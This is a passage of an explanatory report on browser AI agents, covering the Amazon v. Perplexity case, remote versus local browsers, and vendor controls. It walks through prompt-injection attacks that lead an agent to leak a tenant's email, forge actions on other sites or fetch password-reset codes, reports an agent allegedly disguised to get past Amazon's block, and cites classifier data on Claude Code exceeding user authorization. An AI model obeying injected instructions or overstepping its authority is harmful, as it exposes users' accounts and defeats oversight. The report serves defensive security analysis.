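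WebArena runs offline on self-hosted sites that imitate shops, forums and content management systems. Accounts on these sites are test accounts, and a cookie from the tenant's real webmail would be useless there. Both benchmarks also fix their tasks in advance, so they don't measure the main benefit of a logged-in session, which is that it makes more tasks possible. A model could score 100% on either benchmark and still be unable to find the landlord's email without access to the tenant's account.

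OpenAI's results don't compare the same agent with and without logins. A useful test would give one model the same errands twice, first in a signed-in browser and then in a clean one where the user has to take over for each login, and count the errands finished and the minutes of the user's time. *Why Johnny Can't Use Agents* (2025) is closer to this than the benchmarks are, because it involved real users. In the study, 31 people who were new to such products tried tasks with Operator or Manus, another commercial agent. But the study varied the task and the product, and was not designed to isolate the effect of logins.

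### What a browser was worth to its vendor

Vendors also had commercial reasons to want a place in the user's browser, and the best documented is distribution. Yang and colleagues report that about 60% of the people who used Comet's agent during the study first did so in its last three weeks, after Perplexity opened the browser to everyone on 2 October. The rest had started over the previous twelve weeks.

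Browsing data is another possible motive. By default, OpenAI did not train its models on the pages people browsed in Atlas, though users could opt in. If users had already allowed training on their chats, that permission also covered their chats in Atlas, including web pages they attached and browser memories that informed the answers. OpenAI therefore stood to gain some training data. It also gained a memory of what people read, which could make ChatGPT more useful and harder to leave. The benefit to OpenAI from this memory is an inference, since the company presented browser memories only as a help to the user.

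Vendors plausibly wanted independence from Chrome, but this motive is harder to document. A company that offers an extension depends on Google's browser and its rules for extensions, while Google sells a competing agent. OpenAI's launch post for Atlas doesn't mention this motive. It also couldn't explain the whole move into users' browsers, because Anthropic built an extension that runs only in Chrome. Perplexity gained only partial independence, since its Comet browser uses Chrome's open-source code.

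### Amazon v. Perplexity

An agent that shops in a customer's account has the customer's permission, but Amazon argues that it needs the site's permission too. According to the appeals court's opinion in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI* (Smith, 2026), Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive before Comet's release that Perplexity's AI products could not use Amazon's store, and repeated this after the launch. Perplexity chose not to identify the agent in Comet's user-agent string, a line of text that identifies the visiting software to a site. That label would have allowed Amazon to block the agent.

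Amazon's complaint also alleges that an update to Perplexity's Comet got around a barrier within a day of Amazon putting it up on 19 August 2025, according to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*. The companies dispute whether Perplexity knowingly changed the user-agent string after Amazon first blocked the agent.

Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main federal law against hacking, and a similar California law. Amazon demanded that Perplexity be open about its agent and respect Amazon's right to limit what the agent does in private customer accounts, according to the complaint quoted in ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *Amazon sues Perplexity for alleged violations of Computer Fraud & Abuse Act* (2025).

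Perplexity responded publicly that its agent only carries out purchases on the user's direct instructions, and that Amazon was trying to "eliminate user rights" (The Decoder, *A court battle over Perplexity's Comet agent*). It also said that users' credentials stay on their own computers (Insurance Journal, 2025). Storing credentials locally addresses concerns about stolen passwords, but the agent still sends Perplexity's servers screenshots of the browser, which can show a customer's account.

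Perplexity accused Amazon of caring more about showing people advertisements. The Decoder likewise infers that shopping agents could threaten Amazon's income from sponsored products. This is a reasonable guess about Amazon's motive, but it doesn't affect whether Amazon may refuse agents access.

Amazon won at first, when the district court granted a preliminary injunction on 9 March 2026. The order would have kept Comet's agent out of customers' accounts while the case continued. Cooley's *Ninth Circuit Rules on AI Agent 'Access' to Third-Party Websites Under CFAA* (2026) explains that the judge thought Amazon likely to win because it had not authorized the access, regardless of what its customers had allowed. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) describes a precedent for this view, the 2016 case Facebook v. Power Ventures, in which the Ninth Circuit held that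 a site could revoke another company's access even though users had willingly shared their credentials.

The judge had called the decision close, and the appeals court suspended the order while it considered the case. On 4 August 2026, a panel of the Ninth Circuit threw out the injunction. The panel found that Perplexity had probably not "accessed" Amazon's computers, so it did not decide whose permission counts. As Smith's opinion describes it, the browser on the customer's computer requests a page from Amazon, the agent sends screenshots of the page to Perplexity, and Perplexity sends back instructions. Perplexity's servers never contact Amazon's directly. The panel concluded that it is the customer who enters Amazon's computers, using the agent as a tool.

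Amazon had argued that the agent is more than a browser because it acts autonomously under the direction of Perplexity's servers. The panel was wary of this reading of the law, which might have made criminals of customers who used the agent. The law is mainly a criminal statute, so courts resolve its ambiguities in the defendant's favor. The panel also found Amazon's evidence of security risks weak. Only one of the risks Amazon's expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon.

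This reasoning depends heavily on where the browser runs. Operator's browser ran on OpenAI's computers, so those computers contacted the sites it visited. A vendor with a remote browser therefore could not use Perplexity's main argument, that none of its machines ever reached Amazon's. A court might still decide that the user was the one accessing the site, and the opinion doesn't address remote browsers. For now, an agent that works in people's accounts may be legally safer in the user's own browser, at least under the hacking laws.

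The panel also limited its ruling to the facts before it, left open whether Perplexity could be liable on other grounds, and said Amazon could still regulate how customers use its store through its terms of service. Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the agent "uniquely reckless", according to Law360's *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026) reports that the court left the ruling in place on 10 September.

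Amazon then turned to contract law. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). The accusation could matter because the panel left open whether different facts would change its answer on access.

The day before, Amazon had begun blocking Muse, Meta's AI assistant, after Meta declined to remove Amazon from it. Amazon objected that Muse did not identify itself and appeared to store customers' credentials. Meta had said at Muse's launch that the assistant uses credentials from secure storage without seeing them. Amazon told Muse users in a notice that access by an unauthorized agent violates conditions "to which our customers have agreed".

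As of late September 2026, Amazon was suing Perplexity under the amended complaint. If Amazon's contract argument succeeds, a customer's permission may not be enough, because the customer will already have agreed not to let such an agent in.

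## What each arrangement protects, reasoned from its design

Suppose a prompt injection makes a browser agent follow an attacker's instructions. Much of what the attacker can then read or do can be worked out from the product's design, without testing it.

### What a remote browser keeps out of reach

*Mind the Web* (Shapira, Gandhi and colleagues, 2025) sorts web agents by what they can access. An agent that runs as a browser extension can access the user's tabs and active sessions and, with the right permissions, the computer's files. An agent that launches a fresh browser on the user's machine starts without cookies or saved passwords but can access the files. An agent in a remote browser starts with none of these.

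If someone misleads an agent in a remote browser, the following stay out of its reach:

- The files and other programs on the user's computer.
- The tabs, history, saved passwords and cookies in the user's everyday browser. OpenAI says ChatGPT's cloud browser uses none of them, nor the user's extensions.
- The user's camera and microphone. An agent in the user's own browser may inherit permission to use them from a site such as Google Meet.
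- The home or office network. A router's settings page or a company's internal wiki often responds only to machines on the same network. OpenAI recommends the browser in its desktop app for local development, which involves pages that a programmer's own computer serves and that a browser in the cloud normally can't open.

A remote browser also limits the damage from ordinary software flaws. The security firm Trail of Bits warns in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026) that many browsers with built-in agents lag weeks or months behind on security patches. An injection could therefore send the agent to a page that exploits a known flaw and takes over the browser, but if the browser is remote, the machine at risk belongs to the vendor.

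Atlas's agent ran on the user's computer with some isolation from the rest of the device, and OpenAI barred it from running code in the browser, downloading files and installing extensions. But the software that enforced these limits ran on the same machine as the user's files, so a flaw in it could have exposed them. A remote machine doesn't have those files unless the user uploads them.

None of this protects an account once the user signs in to it through the remote browser. If the tenant signs in to webmail there, a misled agent can search the messages and send new ones in the tenant's name, just as it could on the tenant's laptop. Outside researchers showed in 2025 that attackers could exploit this kind of access in Operator.

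### The sessions on the vendor's computers

A remote browser needs a session cookie to work in the tenant's mailbox, and that cookie is then stored on the vendor's computers. An intruder or a dishonest employee who copied it could probably open the mailbox until the session ended. The vendor may also hold sessions for many people, which would make its computers a more attractive target than any one laptop.

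When an agent runs in the user's own browser, the cookies stay on the user's computer, but the vendor still receives much of what the agent sees. Anthropic warns users of Claude in Chrome that screenshots capture whatever is visible in the tabs Claude is working in and become part of the conversation. A screenshot of the inbox shows the vendor one page of it, while a cookie could give the vendor access to the whole mailbox, including future messages.

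OpenAI's terms for ChatGPT agent, which it has since withdrawn, give an idea of how much trust a remote browser requires. Screenshots stayed in the conversation history until the user deleted the chat. According to OpenAI, a limited number of authorized staff and service providers could view chats and screenshots to investigate abuse, provide support, handle legal matters or, unless the user had opted out, improve its models. These terms covered content and didn't permit staff to use the cookies to enter anyone's accounts.

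Users can reduce this risk by clearing the remote browser's data, but they will have to sign in again next time. Signing out of webmail on the laptop usually wouldn't help, because the laptop and the remote browser have separate sessions.

### How an agent carries data between sites

An agent can carry data past the same-origin policy because of its interaction history, according to *Same-Origin Policy for Agentic Browsers*. The history contains the user's requests, the pages the agent has observed and its own responses. For the tenant, an attack could go like this:

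1. The agent reads the landlord's email in the mailbox, and the text enters its history.
2. The agent opens a public listings page on which an attacker has hidden instructions.
3. The model reads the instructions while the email is still in its history.
4. If the injection works, the agent types the email into a comment box on the listings page. The browser treats this as ordinary typing.

The hidden instructions act like a malicious script, but with access to everything in the agent's history. They matter a great deal in this sequence, because the researchers saw no leaks when the paper's agents visited separate pages in turn and none contained an injection. The agents did leak data without any attacker when one page was embedded in another.

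An agent can also leak information without copying any text. *AgentTell* (2026) tests, across six models and 9,760 sessions, whether an agent's choices on one site reveal private facts from another, with no malicious content and the same-origin policy intact. For example, an agent might read in the tenant's mail that the lease ends on the 31st and open only flats available before that date. The listings site could then infer the deadline from the clicks.

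An attacker may also want the agent to act on another site. A malicious page gets the agent to fill in and submit a form on a site where the user is signed in, and the browser attaches the user's cookie. Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026) call this cross-origin action forgery in *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, and conclude that in such cases the same-origin policy is only as strong as the agent's defenses against prompt injection. This is a serious loss because browser developers have spent decades hardening the policy, while a model's resistance to injection varies from one attempt to the next.

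Parker's warning about bypassing site isolation concerns an unrestricted agent, but some browser assistants are much more limited. In Roesner and Kohlbrenner's tests, Firefox's AI mode received only the text of the outer page, after the user clicked a button to summarize it. An injection could still corrupt the summary. But the assistant couldn't click or type, so an injection couldn't make it submit a form on another site, and the assistant couldn't book the tenant's viewing either.

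Trail of Bits proposes extending the same-origin policy to agents. Once the conversation contains material from one origin, the agent could send requests only to that origin, and once it contains material from several, the agent could send none. This would stop many thefts, but it would also stop the tenant's task, because the agent couldn't open the booking form on another site after reading the landlord's email.

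Zverev, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *SPIDES*, argue that restoring the policy is neither necessary nor sufficient. Many tasks, like the tenant's booking, require moving data between sites. A single site can also hold both private and public material, so a misled agent could copy confidential account details into a public comment without crossing any origin.

All these arguments also apply to remote browsers. An agent in a cloud browser signed in to two sites can carry data between them as easily as one on a laptop. But a laptop's everyday browser is likely to be signed in to many more sites.

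### Twelve accounts, two of them needed

Suppose the tenant is signed in to 12 sites on a laptop, including webmail, a bank and several shops. The letting agency on Mill Road now takes bookings only through its own portal, where the tenant also has an account. The agent needs the webmail account to find the landlord's message and the portal account to book the viewing. The table shows how many accounts a misled agent could use through the browser's sessions.

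| Arrangement | Needed accounts within reach | Other accounts within reach | Total | Can the agent finish the task? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote browser, signed out | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| Remote browser, signed in to the two sites | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |
| Remote browser, signed in to the two sites and with three older sessions | 2 | 3 | 5 | Yes |
| User's own browser | 2 | 10 | 12 | Yes |
| User's own browser in logged-out mode | 0 | 0 | 0 | Not unless the tenant approves both logins, which raises the total to 2 |
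| User's own browser, limited to the task's sites | 2 | 0 | 2 | Yes |

Without access to any accounts, the agent can't even find out which times the landlord offered. It needs access to at least two accounts to finish, and the tenant can limit it to two either in the cloud or on the laptop.

The remote browser is the more robust of those two arrangements because the other ten sessions don't exist there, so an injection can't use them. The user's own browser contains all 12 sessions and relies on a control to keep the agent away from those ten, as in Chrome's design for limiting an agent to relevant sites. If that control fails, all 12 sessions are exposed.

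The remote browser's advantage can also shrink over time. Each errand may leave another session behind, and the three older ones already put five accounts within reach. If the tenant keeps using the remote browser without clearing it, the browser could end up holding sessions for all 12 accounts.

Connectors can give an agent access to accounts that the table leaves out. When ChatGPT's cloud browser could not yet sign in to sites, OpenAI suggested using it to track a package with information from a connected email account. So an agent may be able to read the user's mail even if its browser is signed out.

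The totals also count all accounts equally, though access to some accounts can open others. OpenAI's help page for ChatGPT agent describes a malicious comment that directs the agent to fetch a password reset code from Gmail and send it to an attacker's site. With codes like that, an attacker might get into some of the tenant's other ten accounts, even though the agent's browser was never signed in to them. Accounts that also require a code from the tenant's phone would be harder to take over. A session with a sign-in provider carries a similar risk, since one login can open many sites.

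Anthropic's descriptions of another product show how much a default can matter. *Claude gets its own browser in Cowork* introduces a separate browser on the user's computer, into which users can bring their logins site by site. According to the announcement, banking, email and single sign-on sites are left out unless the user includes them. But according to Anthropic's help page, every site in the list starts selected, with those sensitive sites labeled and placed first. A tenant who accepted the defaults could keep the most powerful accounts away from Claude under the first description, but would give it access to all 12 under the second.

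### Three factors in the expected harm

The harm to expect from an agent on a given task is roughly the product of three factors:

expected harm = chance of meeting an attack × chance that the attack succeeds × damage within reach

OpenAI's *Operator System Card* (2025) makes a similar distinction. When OpenAI released Operator's model to developers, it warned that using the model outside a browser could expose it to more injections and, separately, that a successful injection could do more damage on a local operating system. It recommended isolating the model, for example in a virtual machine.

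Model training lowers the chance that an attack succeeds. OpenAI trains its agents against attacks found by its own automated attacker, and in vendors' tests, attack success rates fell sharply after such training. But training doesn't limit what an attacker can reach once an attack succeeds. If an injection gets past a well-trained model in the tenant's own browser, the attacker can still reach all 12 accounts.

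Isolation mainly limits the damage an attack can do. *Exploring the Risks of ChatGPT's Atlas Browser*, from Zenity Labs, points out that account isolation can also lower the chance that the agent encounters an attack. An agent logged in to email, a calendar and social media reads messages, invitations and posts from other people, any of which may contain an injection. An attacker who knows the user's email address can send an injection and wait for the agent to read it. If the agent is logged out, the attacker has to guess which public pages it will visit.

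As a hypothetical example of how the factors combine, suppose one task in 200 encounters an attack, 10% of attacks succeed, and a successful attack costs the tenant $300 for each account within reach.

| Change | Calculation | Expected harm per task |
|---|---|---|
| None: 12 accounts, 10% success | 1/200 × 10% × $3,600 | $1.80 |
| Isolation: 2 accounts, 10% success | 1/200 × 10% × $600 | $0.30 |
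| Training: 12 accounts, 1.67% success | 1/200 × 1.67% × $3,600 | $0.30 |
| Both | 1/200 × 1.67% × $600 | $0.05 |

On these numbers, training would have to cut the attack success rate to a sixth to reduce expected harm as much as isolation does by removing ten accounts. Using both cuts expected harm to a thirty-sixth of the original, so a vendor has no reason to choose between them unless isolation interferes with the task.

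The result changes if some accounts matter more than others. Suppose the mailbox is worth as much to an attacker as the other 11 accounts together. Because the viewing requires the mailbox, cutting the total from 12 accounts to two removes only about 45% of the damage (10 parts out of 22). If the task needed two of the minor accounts instead, the same cut would remove about 91%. Account isolation therefore helps least with tasks such as going through email, which may be where people most want a signed-in agent.

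The factors also affect one another. OpenAI acknowledges that a browser agent becomes a more valuable target as it helps users get more done, so giving an agent access to more accounts may attract more attacks as well as increase the damage from each. Removing accounts could therefore reduce risk by more than the formula implies.

Repeated attempts also help an attacker more against training than against isolation. If a model resists 99% of attacks and faces 100 of them, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 63%, assuming the attempts are independent. Attackers who learn from their failures could do better. With isolation, they can't use a logged-in session that the browser doesn't hold, however often they try, though they might still trick the user into logging in.

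### How much the location matters

The remote browser largely protected the user's computer. A misled Operator could not have opened a document on the tenant's laptop, whatever the tenant had signed in to. The remote browser also protected accounts the tenant never opened in it, except any that an attacker could reach through the mailbox.

But many people now keep their documents, photographs and correspondence in online accounts. If the tenant's tax records are in Google Drive and the agent is signed in to Google, keeping the agent off the laptop doesn't protect them. A remote browser is a much better safeguard for someone whose valuable files are on the computer and whose errands need only a shop account. Once the user signs in to email there, the remote browser no longer protects the email from the agent, and the vendor also holds a logged-in session.

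Once the user signs in to a site, a misled agent can do the same things in that account from a remote browser as from the user's laptop, because the site gives both sessions the same powers. Location still affects whether the agent can reach the other accounts open in the laptop's browser. In the tenant's case, signing in to the two sites remotely leaves ten accounts out of reach that an unrestricted agent on the laptop could use.

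Most of that gap comes from the logged-in sessions rather than from where the browser runs, and a user can close it without a remote browser. Anthropic suggests that people using Claude in Chrome consider a separate browser profile with no access to sensitive accounts. Trail of Bits recommends that developers run an agent's tools in a separate browser instance so the tools can't reuse the user's cookies. It concedes that this sacrifices much of these products' convenience and that asking users to sign in again adds friction.

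If the tenant used a separate profile on the laptop and signed in to only webmail and the portal, the agent could reach only those two accounts, as in the cloud. The remote browser would still do more to protect the home network and contain a flaw in the browser itself. The separate profile would be more private because the session cookies would stay on the tenant's computer.

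## The controls that took the place of isolation

An agent in a remote browser can't use a bank login that the browser doesn't hold. The user's own browser may be logged in to the bank, so other controls have to keep a misled agent from using that login. Vendors limit the sites an agent can reach and the actions it can take, and they screen the pages it reads.

Several of these controls predate the agents in users' own browsers. Operator launched with confirmations, a watch mode and a monitor for prompt injection, in addition to its isolation. OpenAI carried some of these controls over to Atlas, where much more depended on them.

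### Limits on reach

Logged-out mode, in which Atlas's agent worked without the user's existing logins, came closest to restoring account isolation. The tenant's agent could have searched public flat listings this way, but webmail would have shown it a login page. OpenAI recommended the mode to users who wanted to reduce their exposure to injections. But users had to choose it, and they then lost much of the benefit of having an agent in a logged-in browser.

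Atlas also had a switch in the address bar for hiding a site from ChatGPT, which then couldn't read the page or store memories of it. The tenant could have hidden the bank's site and left webmail visible, but would have had to remember to hide each sensitive site.

Claude in Chrome relies more on site permissions. On sites where Claude needs approval, the user can allow a single action, allow all future actions on that site, or decline, according to Anthropic's *Claude in Chrome permissions guide*. With standing permission for a site, Claude still asks before downloading a file, entering potentially sensitive information or granting an authorization. But a standing permission for webmail covers the whole mailbox, as a session cookie does.

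The extension's older side panel can tie permission to a task. Claude proposes a plan that names the sites it expects to use. Once the user approves the plan, Claude has to ask before using any others. In the newer panel, which Anthropic calls the Cowork panel, Claude starts work without a plan for the user to approve.

Blocking categories of sites does little to protect users' accounts. According to Anthropic's *Use Claude in Chrome safely*, Claude can't open adult sites or known sources of pirated content, and it asks for permission before opening financial sites. Anthropic acknowledges that its lists probably miss some sites. More importantly, the blocked categories don't include the accounts an attacker would most want, such as webmail. Blocking those would make the extension useless for many of the tasks people install it for.

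Bans on downloading files and running code mainly protect the computer, so they replace part of device isolation. Atlas's agent couldn't download files or run code. Anthropic allows its extension to download files with the user's approval, except from untrusted sources. The extension can also insert JavaScript into web pages, which is one reason Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise particular caution when using it.

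### Limits on actions

A confirmation requires the user to approve an action before the agent takes it. OpenAI trained Operator to ask before finalizing anything that affected the outside world, such as a purchase or an email. The company chose these actions by how much harm they could do and how easily someone could reverse that harm.

Confirmations guard against ordinary mistakes as well as attacks. Before adding any safeguards, OpenAI ran the model on 100 tasks of the kind it expected from users. The model made 13 errors that caused some nuisance. Eight were easy to reverse, but the other five included an email to the wrong person and a wrongly dated reminder to take medication. OpenAI estimates that confirmations cut the risk from such mistakes by about 90%. Confirmations depended on the model recognizing that it should ask, which it did 92% of the time in a separate test.

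On email and certain other sites, watch mode paused Operator automatically, without a request from the model, if the user became inactive or left the page. The user could resume the task on returning. Atlas had a similar pause on sites such as those of financial institutions. These pauses made it more likely that someone was there to stop a bad action, but they couldn't ensure that the person was reading the screen.

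Some vendors leave certain steps to the user. Chrome's auto browse may ask the user to take over to finish a payment, accept terms of service or create an account, according to Google's *Ask Gemini in Chrome to complete tasks for you with auto browse*. Anthropic goes further and prohibits Claude in Chrome from making purchases, creating accounts or permanently deleting emails and files, whatever permissions the user has given.

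### Screening what the agent reads

Chrome and Claude in Chrome both use classifiers to look for injected instructions, but they respond differently when they find them. Chrome's classifier checks every page the agent sees while the planning model works. If it classifies content as deliberately aimed at the model, it blocks actions based on that content. Anthropic uses probes to scan the results that web tools return to Claude, such as the contents of a page or email. When a probe detects a likely attack, Claude receives a warning to treat the content with suspicion and, if necessary, check with the user. Claude then decides what to do, although a separate classifier may still block the action.

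OpenAI doubts that this kind of screening can be the main defense. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) reproduces an attack that outside researchers reported in 2025. The attack was an ordinary-looking office email about a restructuring, which mentioned in passing that the reader's assistant had full authorization to look up an employee's details and submit them to a "compliance validation system". It worked half the time in testing. According to OpenAI, filters don't usually catch an attack this well developed because they would have to detect a lie, often without enough context.

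That is a good argument against relying on filters alone, but a filter can still remove cruder attacks. Google and Anthropic both use theirs alongside other controls.

OpenAI tries to limit what a successful attack can achieve. Its Safe Url system tries to detect when ChatGPT is about to send a third party something it learned in the conversation. ChatGPT then either shows the user the information and asks for confirmation, or blocks the transfer and looks for another way to finish the task. In Atlas, OpenAI applied Safe Url to navigations and bookmarks, which could leak data through a web address. OpenAI doesn't mention text that the agent types into a form, so the system may not have stopped an agent from pasting the landlord's email into a comment box.

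### Buying a lamp in Chrome

Google's design for Chrome combines these controls. Suppose the tenant, who is signed in to webmail, a bank and several shops, asks auto browse to find a well-reviewed desk lamp for under $40 and buy it from a shop where the tenant has an account. An attacker has hidden instructions in a customer review on the shop's site. In the full design that Parker describes, with some details from Google's help page, the task would go like this:

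1. **The plan.** Gemini shows the tenant how it intends to do the task. The tenant checks the plan and clicks "Start Task".
2. **The planning model.** This is the model that reads web pages and proposes each action. Google trains it on known attacks and directs it to prefer the user's instructions over anything on a page. It remains the part most exposed to injection. Its first proposal is to open a site that reviews lamps.
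3. **The origin check.** A gating function decides whether the review site is relevant to the task. It sees no untrusted web content, so a page can't argue its way in. The function puts the review site in a read-only set, where the agent can take in content but can't click or type. The shop goes in a read-writable set, where the agent can do both. These are the Agent Origin Sets. Webmail and the bank are in neither. If the review site carries an advertisement in a frame from an unrelated origin, the model never receives it.
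4. **The page check.** The agent opens the shop's site and the injection classifier scans it. Suppose the classifier misses the malicious review, and the review misleads the planning model.
5. **The User Alignment Critic.** The planning model now proposes opening webmail to look for password reset codes. A variant of the critic checks the new origin, finds it irrelevant to buying a lamp and refuses. The planning model next proposes changing the delivery address in the tenant's shop account. The shop is already in the read-writable set, so the origin check doesn't help, but the critic reviews the action itself. It vetoes the change as unrelated to the tenant's goal and tells the planning model to try again. After repeated failures, the planning model can return control to the tenant.
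6. **The password manager.** The tenant's session at the shop has expired. Chrome asks permission before it lets Google Password Manager sign in. The planning model has no direct access to the password.
7. **The final confirmation.** At the payment page, the agent tries to stop and either gets the tenant's permission to continue or asks the tenant to complete the purchase.

The critic is a separate Gemini model that receives only metadata about a proposed action, never the unfiltered page. An attacker therefore can't address it directly, as the review addressed the planning model. But without the page, the critic may have trouble telling that a button labeled "Continue" actually places an order. Parker concedes that the critic has less context, but argues that its job is simpler because it only has to approve or reject.

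Chrome also runs a fixed check on web addresses that the planning model composes, and allows only those that are known and public. Without this check, a misled model could put private information into an address on an attacker's server, and opening the address would send the information to the attacker.

An attacker might still succeed in using hidden text to steer the agent toward one seller's overpriced lamp, because the shop is relevant and adding a lamp to the cart matches the request. The tenant would have to notice at the payment page that a better lamp was available. So the design seems better at keeping an agent on its task than at protecting the choices it makes within that task.

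The read-only set also helps less with webmail than with a page of lamp reviews. To find the landlord's message, the agent has to type in the search field and click on a result. Webmail would therefore probably have to be read-writable, and only the critic and the confirmation before sending could then stop a misled agent from sending mail.

Google first shipped a simpler version that tracked only the read-writable set. Parker says this was meant to show how the limits affected real tasks before Google tightened them, but doesn't describe how the simpler version treated sites that the agent only needed to read. Chrome may have put those sites in the same set, which would have let the agent type there too, or it may have left reading unrestricted. When Roesner and Kohlbrenner tested Chrome with Gemini in January and February 2026, it met the preconditions for an attack that steals content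 from a page embedded in another. That suggests Chrome was not yet withholding embedded content as strictly as the full design requires.

Google's later descriptions don't make clear whether it has added the read-only set. Berschadski (2026), a product director for Chrome Enterprise, wrote *Future Mode Part 2* in August, eight months after Parker. It describes limiting the agent to origins "strictly relevant to the immediate task" but doesn't distinguish reading from writing. Google's help page is equally general.

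### Defaults, choices and administrators

Many of these controls protect only people who turn them on, so the defaults matter. The table compares each product's default behavior, the options users can choose, and the settings administrators can impose. The Atlas entries describe the product at launch.

| Product | By default | The user's choices | The administrator's controls |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atlas | Agent uses existing logins; pauses on some sensitive sites; can't run code or download files | Logged-out mode; hiding a site from ChatGPT | Whether Enterprise and Edu users have Atlas |
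| Claude in Chrome | Claude uses existing logins; in the Cowork panel, a classifier approves actions | Manual approval, or no approval at all; site permissions | Extension on or off; allowed and blocked sites |
| Comet | Agent uses existing logins; asks before logins and purchases, according to Perplexity | Permission once or ongoing; blocking the agent on chosen sites; turning its web actions off | Which kinds of action the assistant can take |
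| Chrome auto browse | Agent uses existing logins; Chrome limits it to relevant sites and asks for confirmations | Approving the plan; letting the password manager sign in; turning auto browse off | Auto browse on or off; allowed and blocked addresses |

The evidence conflicts on whether Comet's agent asks for approval before it acts. Reviewers for the AI Agent Index found that they could pause or stop the agent, but noted that they hadn't encountered a situation in which it asked for approval. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (2026), the accompanying paper, contrasts this with ChatGPT agent, which asked before sensitive operations. However, Perplexity has described an update in which the assistant asks before it logs in to an account or makes a purchase, as reported in The Hans India's *Perplexity’s Comet Assistant Gets Major Upgrade With More Transparency, Control and Safety*. The reviewers may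 have used an earlier version, or may never have reached a step that triggers the request.

Comet's users can also block tasks on particular sites and switch off the assistant's web actions, according to TestingCatalog's *Comet update centralizes data controls with Privacy Snapshot*. *Comet Enterprise AI Browser*, a guide by the consultancy gend.co, reports that company administrators can restrict the kinds of action the assistant takes, but gives little detail on how.

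Anthropic gives administrators firmer controls than it gives individual users. Administrators can restrict Claude to an allowlist of sites and block sites regardless of what users permit. Anthropic recommends starting with a restrictive allowlist. But it has also changed the extension's default setting on Enterprise plans. An earlier version of its page for administrators listed the extension as off by default. The current version lists it as on by default, except for organizations that had already disabled it or that use Anthropic's configuration for US health-privacy law.

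Google's *Gemini in Chrome* lists one policy that governs auto browse and two more for the addresses where it may or may not act. Google has made auto browse available to eligible users of Workspace, its office suite, in the United States. Companies that pay for Chrome Enterprise Premium can also inspect the data an agent moves and apply an employee's access restrictions to the agent. Berschadski explains that an agent can't open or export anything the employee isn't authorized to. A misled agent could still do a lot of damage with the access the employee does have.

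### Fixed rules and model judgment

A fixed rule gives the same result no matter how persuasive a web page is. A control that depends on a model can handle situations nobody listed in advance, but an attacker may find wording that changes its decision. Many of the controls combine fixed rules with a model's judgment.

| Control | What a fixed rule does | What a model decides |
|---|---|---|
| Logged-out mode | Withholds existing logins | Nothing about existing logins |
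| Administrators' site lists | Allow or block each address | Nothing |
| Watch mode | Pauses when the user leaves or becomes inactive | Nothing, as OpenAI describes it |
| Chrome's confirmation for banking and medical sites | Checks the address against a list | Nothing |
| Agent Origin Sets | Keep the agent to the approved origins | Which origins are relevant |
| User Alignment Critic | Hides the page from the critic | Whether an action serves the user's goal |
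| Confirmations before purchases and messages | Little that vendors have described | Whether an action needs the user's approval |
| Injection classifiers | Run on every page or tool result | Whether the content is an attack |
| Automatic approval in Claude in Chrome | Sends each action to a classifier | Whether the action is safe and matches the request |

The fixed rules mostly concern which sites the agent can access. A browser can easily check whether an address belongs to a bank, but it has no simple rule for checking whether an email to a landlord is the one the user wanted. So once the agent has access to an account, most of the protection inside it depends on a model or on the user.

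Vendors' wording can hide this difference. Anthropic's list of prohibited actions includes making purchases, which software rules could at least partly block. It also includes completing instructions from emails or web content, which no address list or permission setting can recognize. For that item, Anthropic has to rely on Claude and its classifiers to tell instructions from ordinary text, and the difficulty of telling them apart is also what makes prompt injection possible.

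### From the user's approval to a classifier's

Operator's model chose when to ask for approval, and the user then decided whether to send an email or place an order. When Anthropic brought Claude to Chrome, users could have Claude ask before acting or let it act without asking. In August 2026 Anthropic added automatic approval, which uses a classifier instead of the user to approve actions.

Suppose the tenant asks Claude to book the Mill Road viewing through the letting agency's portal. Claude proposes an action, such as typing a time into the form, and the classifier compares it with the tenant's request before the action runs. If the action seems safe and fits the request, it goes ahead. If not, Claude looks for a safer way to finish or asks the tenant. After repeated blocks, the extension goes back to asking permission for each step.

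This is the default in the Cowork panel. Users can return to approving actions manually or choose "Skip all approvals", which lets most actions run unchecked. Some steps, such as entering potentially sensitive information, still need the user's explicit permission in every mode.

Anthropic justifies the change by arguing that people approve permission prompts without reading them. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of Claude Code, Anthropic's agent for programmers, approve 97% of these prompts. Most of the prompts probably concern harmless commands, so the figure alone doesn't prove carelessness. Anthropic therefore ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, it replaced the text of one prompt with a clearly dangerous command and recorded whether the tester approved it.

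Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused. The classifier blocked the same commands in 937 cases, or 89%. Testers refused six commands that the classifier allowed, so having both check every command would have raised the total only to 943. Testers caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts, while the classifier's rate stayed flat.

The gap is too large to dismiss, but the testers had less reason to be careful than most users because they worked in a test environment and had no projects of their own to lose. People might also do better with browser prompts, since a shell command is harder to read than a question about paying $38 for a lamp. And Anthropic was testing its own product, which customers use more when it interrupts them less.

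Records of real use show a similar pattern. Anthropic examined Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged for review. Serious harm that the user hadn't explicitly requested appeared in 6.3% of the manually approved sessions and 2.4% of those with automatic approval. Users mostly chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that bypassed permission checks, and for those users a classifier adds review where there was none.

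The case against automatic approval is that a model still makes the last check before an action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that, in a small sample of 52 cases from actual work in which Claude had gone beyond what a user authorized, an earlier version of the classifier missed 17%, or about nine. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the classifier identified the danger but mistook something the user had said for consent. The same problem could arise with a browser agent. If the tenant asks Claude to sort out the viewing, it may be unclear whether that includes canceling a dentist's appointment scheduled for the same time.

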